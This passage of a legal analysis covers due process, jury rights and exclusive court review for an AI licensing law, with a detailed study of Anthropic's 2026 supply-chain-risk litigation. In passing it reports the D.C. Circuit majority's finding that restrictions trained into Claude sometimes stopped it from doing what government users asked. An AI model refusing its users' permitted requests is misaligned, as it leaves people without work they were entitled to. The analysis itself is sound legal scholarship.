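Pellworth's loss would be harder to reverse, because the APA gives it no compensation for months of lost revenue. The risk of a mistake is also considerable when experts disagree about whether ten attempts at a break-in make a fair test. But someone might use the model to attack a power grid while the parties prepare for a hearing. That danger is a good reason to switch the model off before the hearing, but the office could still call Pellworth that morning to ask whether the office had misread the test.

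In an emergency, courts have long allowed officials to act before holding a hearing, for example by seizing diseased food. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow the same for a dangerous AI model. The person affected must still get a prompt hearing afterward, and two cases about people who were suspended show what that requires.

In Barry v. Barchi (1979), a test after a race in New York found a drug in a horse trained by John Barchi. He denied knowing about the drug, and two lie-detector tests supported him, but state officials suspended him for 15 days. The Supreme Court accepted the suspension without a full hearing beforehand, because the drug test gave officials good reason to act. But the law set no date for a later hearing and gave the board 30 days after it to decide. Barchi could have served his whole suspension before anyone ruled on it, and the justices held that this violated due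 process.

The government won in Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) v. Mallen (1988). A grand jury had charged James Mallen, the president of a small Iowa bank, with fraud-related crimes, and the FDIC suspended him from the bank. The law entitled him to a hearing within 30 days of his request and a decision within 60 days of the hearing. The Supreme Court unanimously held that 90 days was not too long. It considered how much the delay would hurt Mallen, why the government needed the time, and how likely it was that the suspension was a mistake. The indictment mattered a great deal because it showed that an independent body had already found reason to believe he had committed a serious crime.

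Ninety days from May 10 is August 8, but the D.C. Circuit would probably not rule for Pellworth until mid-December. No independent body would have examined the evidence before the office acted, either. A court might accept somewhat more delay in a technically difficult case, but seven months without a hearing would be very hard to defend.

The specimen clause doesn't provide for a hearing inside the office, and the D.C. Circuit's review may not be an adequate substitute. If the office issued the order without hearing from Pellworth, the administrative record would contain mostly the office's own evidence, and part (c) would require the judges to defer to the office. Pellworth also needs enough notice to know what to answer. An order that said only that the model was "a danger to national security" would not give adequate notice unless the office soon followed it with at least an unclassified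 explanation. Ralls won that protection in the wind-farm case.

A prompt hearing would make part (d) much safer. In Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a coal mine immediately. A mine owner could ask the Interior Department for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders are fairly safe because the developer can also get a prompt hearing.

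An AI licensing law could copy this. The office could switch off Pellworth's model on May 10, give its reasons by May 12, hear the company's evidence by May 24 and decide by June 9 whether to continue the order. An official who had no part in the original decision should run the hearing. With that schedule, the Due Process Clause would probably not also require that a court be able to grant a stay, at least in an ordinary case. Without any hearing, part (d) would probably fail a challenge from a developer like Pellworth.

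### Juries and fines

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in "Suits at common law" worth more than twenty dollars. In SEC v. Jarkesy (2024), the Securities and Exchange Commission had fined a hedge fund manager $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own administrative law judge. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that he had a right to a jury.

The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the remedy was the most important factor. A fine punishes a wrongdoer, which was historically a job for courts with juries. Courts of equity, which had no juries, issued orders such as injunctions.

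Jarkesy applies less readily to license refusals, revocations and shutdown orders than to fines, because a refusal takes no money from anyone and a revocation or shutdown order resembles an injunction. Pellworth might argue that a revocation for false test reports is a punishment. That argument is plausible, but in Jarkesy the SEC had also barred the fund manager from the securities industry, and the Court based its decision on the fine.

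The government could still argue that fines under an AI law need no jury. Courts recognize an exception for "public rights", which covers matters such as immigration and government benefits. The Supreme Court once applied it to new statutory duties that had no equivalent in the common law. Running an unlicensed AI model has no obvious equivalent either, whereas the securities fraud in Jarkesy closely resembles ordinary fraud. But the Court warned in Jarkesy that courts should apply the exception with care, so a drafter should not depend on it.

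The Supreme Court approved a safer design in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026). The Federal Communications Commission had ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million, and Verizon about $47 million, over their handling of customers' location data. Both companies paid and then argued that they should have had a jury. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for eight justices, disagreed because the companies had not been obliged to pay. To collect, the Justice Department would have had to sue and prove its whole case anew to a jury. Until then, the companies would have owed no interest or penalty for refusing, and the agency could not have held the unpaid order against them. Justice Thomas dissented only because he would have returned the money and let the companies choose again whether to pay.

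An AI law could let the office propose a fine on the same terms. The ban on holding an unpaid fine against a company would be especially important, because Pellworth will need the same office's approval for its next model. The ban would not protect Pellworth completely if it followed the communications law, which lets the agency consider the facts behind an unpaid fine in a later case, provided the company can dispute them. The Justice Department could also block a fine by declining to sue. Congress could avoid this by letting an agency bring its own cases, the Congressional Research Service notes.

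If the Act instead let the office collect fines by itself, part (f) would make the problem worse. A fine is neither a license denial nor a shutdown order, so no court could review it. The drafter should take fines out of part (f) and require the government to collect them in a district court, with a jury if the company wants one.

Under part (e), that jury still could not consider whether the office had been right to switch the model off. Pellworth would point out that the companies in the AT&T case could have contested every fact and legal question at the trial. The government has a good answer, which is that the offense is disobeying the order. In Yakus, the Supreme Court rejected a similar objection from the meat dealers, whose jury had decided only whether they had broken the price rules. If the Act instead fined companies for running "a dangerous model", the danger would be part of the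 offense, and the government would have to prove it to the jury.

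## One dispute in two courts: Anthropic and the Department of War

In March 2026 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic could challenge one label in any proper district court, but the other only in the D.C. Circuit. It won in the California district court but lost in the D.C. Circuit. This dispute has come closer than any other to testing part (a) on an AI developer.

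### A quarrel over two uses of Claude

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms barred them from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks its own targets and fires. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to demand the right to "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree.

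According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth threatened to label the company a supply chain risk if it refused. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label on social media, adding that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The company received formal notices under the two statutes on March 4.

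### Two statutes and two routes to court

The older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. It doesn't assign challenges to a particular court, so Anthropic could sue under the APA wherever the ordinary venue rules allowed. The company sued in northern California, where it is headquartered.

The other statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The power to exclude a supplier is in 41 U.S.C. § 4713, and the review clause is in § 1327. The D.C. Circuit explained in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that a company has 60 days after notice of a "covered procurement action" to petition the D.C. Circuit, and that no other court may review an action under § 4713. The court can set an action aside if it is arbitrary, unconstitutional, beyond the agency's authority or procedurally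 unlawful, or if it lacks substantial support in the record. The government must file the information the official relied on, and it may show classified parts to the judges alone.

Parts (c) and (f) of the specimen clause follow these provisions, though part (b) allows 30 days to file instead of 60. Anthropic filed within five days, so it would have met either deadline.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
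|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" it | The same first two acts, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Notice to the supplier beforehand | The statute does not require it | Required, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
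| Court | Any proper district court | D.C. Circuit only |
| Time to file | Six years (APA) | 60 days |

### Two hundred days

Anthropic filed both cases on March 9, 2026.

| District court in California (§ 3252) | D.C. Circuit in Washington (§ 4713) |
|---|---|
| March 9: Anthropic sues | March 9: Anthropic files a petition for review |
| March 26: the judge grants a preliminary injunction | April 8: three judges refuse a stay but set a fast schedule |
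| April 2: the government appeals to the Ninth Circuit | May 19: the same judges hear argument |
| August 27: the judge rules for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: they deny the petitions, 2–1 |
| | October 13: Anthropic asks for a rehearing |

The exclusive court took 200 days to reach a judgment, longer than the California court's 171. If Pellworth petitioned in mid-May and also waited 200 days, it would get a judgment around December 1, close to the estimate based on TikTok's case.

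Most of Anthropic's wait came after oral argument. The D.C. Circuit shortened briefing from the default 131 days to five weeks and heard argument 41 days after setting the schedule. It then took another 129 days to decide. A deadline for the schedule alone, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would not have shortened those 129 days.

Both judgments are still open to challenge. The two sides agreed to put the Ninth Circuit appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and the government can also contest the August judgment in the Ninth Circuit. As of November 20, the full D.C. Circuit had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected that it would, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, but they show that the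 full court sometimes reverses its panels.

### Whether there was anything to review

Poor wording in § 1327 raised an early doubt about whether the court could hear the case. The clause lets companies challenge "covered procurement actions", such as a ban on contracts with a supplier, but Hegseth had made a "determination", the step that authorizes such actions. In its April order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit told the parties to address whether the government had taken or directed any specific action, and whether the court had jurisdiction.

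If the answer had been no, Anthropic might have had to wait for the Department to reject it for individual contracts, while other customers decided for themselves what the label meant. It could instead have gone to a district court and argued that a determination alone was not an "action", so the bar on other courts did not apply. The government would have replied that Congress wanted all these disputes in one court.

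In September the judges denied the petitions on the merits. A court without jurisdiction must dismiss a case rather than decide it, so the judges evidently accepted that they could review the exclusion. By then several actions could have qualified as reviewable. In early March the Department's chief information officer had ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and in June Hegseth had refused to reconsider. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* also lists a second petition, which the court joined to the first on June 24.

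The specimen clause has a similar weakness because it allows a petition only against an "order". Suppose the licensing office published a finding that Pellworth's model was dangerous but put off the shutdown. Customers might leave that week, yet Pellworth would have no order to petition against, and part (f) would bar it from the other courts. A drafter can prevent this by defining "order" to include a published finding of danger.

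### Harm while the cases were pending

The California judge, Rita Lin, blocked all the measures before her within 17 days, and the government did not seek an emergency stay of her injunction. The D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic's request for a stay after 28 days. It applied the usual four factors but did not assess who was likely to win.

The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover. It treated the constitutional injuries as mainly financial, reasoning that an earlier hearing would have helped the company only by saving contracts and that the dispute had not silenced the company. The judges quoted Amodei's statement that the label would leave the "vast majority" of customers unaffected, and cited evidence that defying the Pentagon had made the company more popular. They weighed Anthropic's injuries against the burden of making the military keep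 an unwanted supplier of important technology during an armed conflict.

Lin had more harm to consider, because her case also covered Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. In her August ruling she accepted Anthropic's estimate that these measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company in alarm. She also considered the risk that other contractors and AI researchers would keep quiet to avoid the same treatment.

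Lin's injunction did not require the Department to use Claude, so it intruded on the military less than the D.C. Circuit feared a stay would. The D.C. Circuit could have attached the same condition to a stay, but that would not have fully addressed its concern, because contractors could still have used Claude in work for the Department.

By mid-April, Anthropic had an injunction against one label, but the other still excluded it from the Department's work. A developer that persuades one court gets only part of the relief it needs if the government can rely on a second statute.

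The government also suggested that § 1327(b) bars the D.C. Circuit from granting a stay. The judges did not decide this because they refused the stay anyway. The suggestion looks weak, because § 1327 does not mention stays, and Scripps-Howard and Nken require clear wording to remove a court's power to grant them. Still, a drafter who drops part (d) should state that the court may grant a stay. Otherwise a company in Pellworth's position could spend its first month offline arguing about whether the court has that power.

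### What counts as a supply chain risk

Both courts applied nearly the same deferential standard, and much of the difference in outcome came from the definitions.

Lin read § 3252 as covering secret acts such as hacking, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. She agreed that officials deserve deference on national security but found very little to defer to. The Department's entire explanation was a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. He wrote it one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

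Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. The company answered with sworn statements that it cannot reach or change a model once the military has installed it, and the government offered nothing to contradict them. The government's lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, though the Department tests each version before using it. Lin observed that many software suppliers could try the same thing. She also cited an email Michael sent Anthropic the day after the designation, which said a deal was "very close".

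In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, concluded that § 4713 does not require a bad motive. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", they wrote, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had sometimes stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The company could not alter a model once it was installed, but this did not reassure the majority, because the Department would soon need a newer one. Katsas had made the same point at the hearing, saying that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

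The courts drew different conclusions from the same incident, in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Lin noted that the executive did nothing to stop it, and that Amodei had told the Department, before it applied the label, that the company had no objection. The D.C. Circuit majority thought the episode had left the Department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. An official could reasonably worry about that, but it seems a better reason to change suppliers than to declare one a security threat.

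Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and therefore covers only deliberate subversion and deception. She warned that, under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label. Anthropic similarly argued in its rehearing request that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words point to a narrower set of threats.

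The majority's best textual argument is that Congress already had the § 3252 definition when it wrote the 2018 law and replaced "an adversary" with "any person". But that change identifies who can be a threat and doesn't settle what they must do to count as one. Henderson's reading gives some effect to the word "maliciously", which hardly matters on the majority's reading because almost any restriction a supplier builds into a product will count as manipulation.

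In an AI licensing law, too, one broad verb in the definition of danger can expand the office's power more than a deferential standard of review does. If the Act covered any model that could "affect" critical infrastructure, Pellworth would have little to argue, even if the judges gave the office no deference.

### A hearing after the decision

Section 4713 normally requires an agency to notify a supplier and hear its response before deciding. The Department skipped that step by claiming urgency. It sent Anthropic its supporting material on March 19, the company responded, and on June 3 Hegseth refused to change his decision. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit held that any error had become harmless because the company had since made its case and failed to change the outcome. It also held that due process allowed the Department to act first and hear Anthropic afterward.

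Section 3252 does not require notice to the supplier, so Lin relied on the Constitution. In her view, the government had taken away a protected liberty by labeling the company a security risk and ending its right to compete for federal work. The government therefore had to hold a hearing first unless there was an emergency, and she saw none. The Department decides when to install a new model, so it had time to ask questions. A hearing could have corrected Michael's mistaken belief that Anthropic could switch Claude off remotely.

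Most of the precedents Lin cited on notice came from the D.C. Circuit, including *Hesai*, which that court had decided nine days earlier. The Pentagon had publicly listed Hesai, a Chinese manufacturer, as a military company without first letting it respond. The D.C. Circuit refused to presume that an earlier response would have made no difference. Hesai's victory was limited, though, because the court sent the matter back but left the label in place.

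The government could argue that the two cases differ because Hegseth did eventually consider Anthropic's response. But his refusal is weak evidence of what he would have done in February. By the time he refused, he had already told the public that his decision was final, and officials rarely find it easy to reverse a decision after saying that. If a later refusal makes a missing hearing harmless, an agency has little reason to hold the hearing on time.

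Lin took a stricter view of procedural errors under § 3252. The Secretary must tell Congress which milder measures he considered and why they would not work, but Hegseth's letters did not discuss any. The risk assessment should have come from the Under Secretary for Intelligence, not from Michael. She refused to treat these errors as harmless because better information might have changed the decision.

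The September ruling is bad for Pellworth because it binds later D.C. Circuit panels unless the full court sets it aside. Suppose the licensing office shut the model down on May 10, sent its evidence two weeks later and rejected the company's answer in August. By the time the judges ruled in December, the government could argue that the missing hearing no longer mattered. Congress could block that argument by making an order lapse if the office misses the hearing date.

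### Why Hegseth acted

Both courts agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's statements about AI safety, but they disagreed about whether those statements had caused the company's exclusion.

Katsas relied on the order of events, in a passage that Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Department included it in a $200 million contract in July 2025. Negotiations continued after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026. The Department acted only after the company had rejected the contract term. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", but the majority thought such language seldom helps a court judge whether an official acted lawfully.

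Lin read the same events differently. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and officials raised that idea only after newspapers had reported the dispute. Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen, which is hard to reconcile with the D.C. Circuit's conclusion that speech had nothing to do with the exclusion.

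The timing doesn't show whether the government excluded Anthropic for its speech or for rejecting the contract term, because Amodei rejected the term and criticized the government in the same public statement. With evidence this evenly mixed, the burden of proof matters a great deal. The D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion. Lin required it to show that speech was a substantial motive, and then required the government to prove that it would have done the same thing anyway. The government could not, partly because its own lawyers argued that Anthropic might tamper with its models whatever the contract allowed, which implies that the company would have been excluded even if it had signed.

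### How much the choice of court mattered

The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower § 3252 definition. A single panel hearing both cases might therefore have struck down one label and upheld the other, so the different outcomes do not by themselves show that a trial court protects developers more than the D.C. Circuit does.

The two courts were also reviewing different measures. Lin had to consider a ban on all business between Anthropic and any military contractor, which the government's lawyers conceded no statute authorized. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they had told her that the § 3252 label itself still allowed contractors to use Claude in work for other customers. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the Department's own supply chain, which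 is easier to explain as a dispute over contract terms.

A trial court's power to hear witnesses made no visible difference, because Lin decided the case without a trial, on documents and sworn statements. She considered some evidence from outside the administrative record, including Michael's email, but wrote that her finding of arbitrariness did not depend on it. She was freer to look beyond the record on the retaliation claim, where the ordinary route may have helped Anthropic a little.

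The judges probably mattered more. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* notes that Trump appointed both Katsas and Rao. Henderson, appointed by a different Republican president, called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing. With one more judge who shared her view of the statute, Anthropic would have won in both courts. When one court has exclusive jurisdiction, a single random assignment determines which judges hear the case.

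Part (a) would not have kept this dispute in one court, because it covers only challenges to the AI Act and orders under it. Anthropic could have reduced the conflict by suing over § 3252 in the trial court in Washington, whose decisions are appealed to the D.C. Circuit, but it had no reason to give up a court it preferred. A clause covering every federal order that restricts an AI model would prevent such splits. It would also have covered the June 2026 export control letter.

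The case is a limited precedent for licensing because the Department was a customer. Both courts accepted that it could buy its AI elsewhere, and Notice & Comment pointed out that it could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. The D.C. Circuit considered Anthropic's losses "relatively contained" because everyone outside the Department could go on using Claude. A shutdown order would leave Pellworth with no customers, which strengthens its case for a stay, though the office would also claim a much wider danger to the public. The retaliation ruling fits licensing even less well. If Pellworth rejected a license condition that restricted its model's output on politics, and the office then shut the model down, the government could not reply that it was merely choosing a different supplier.
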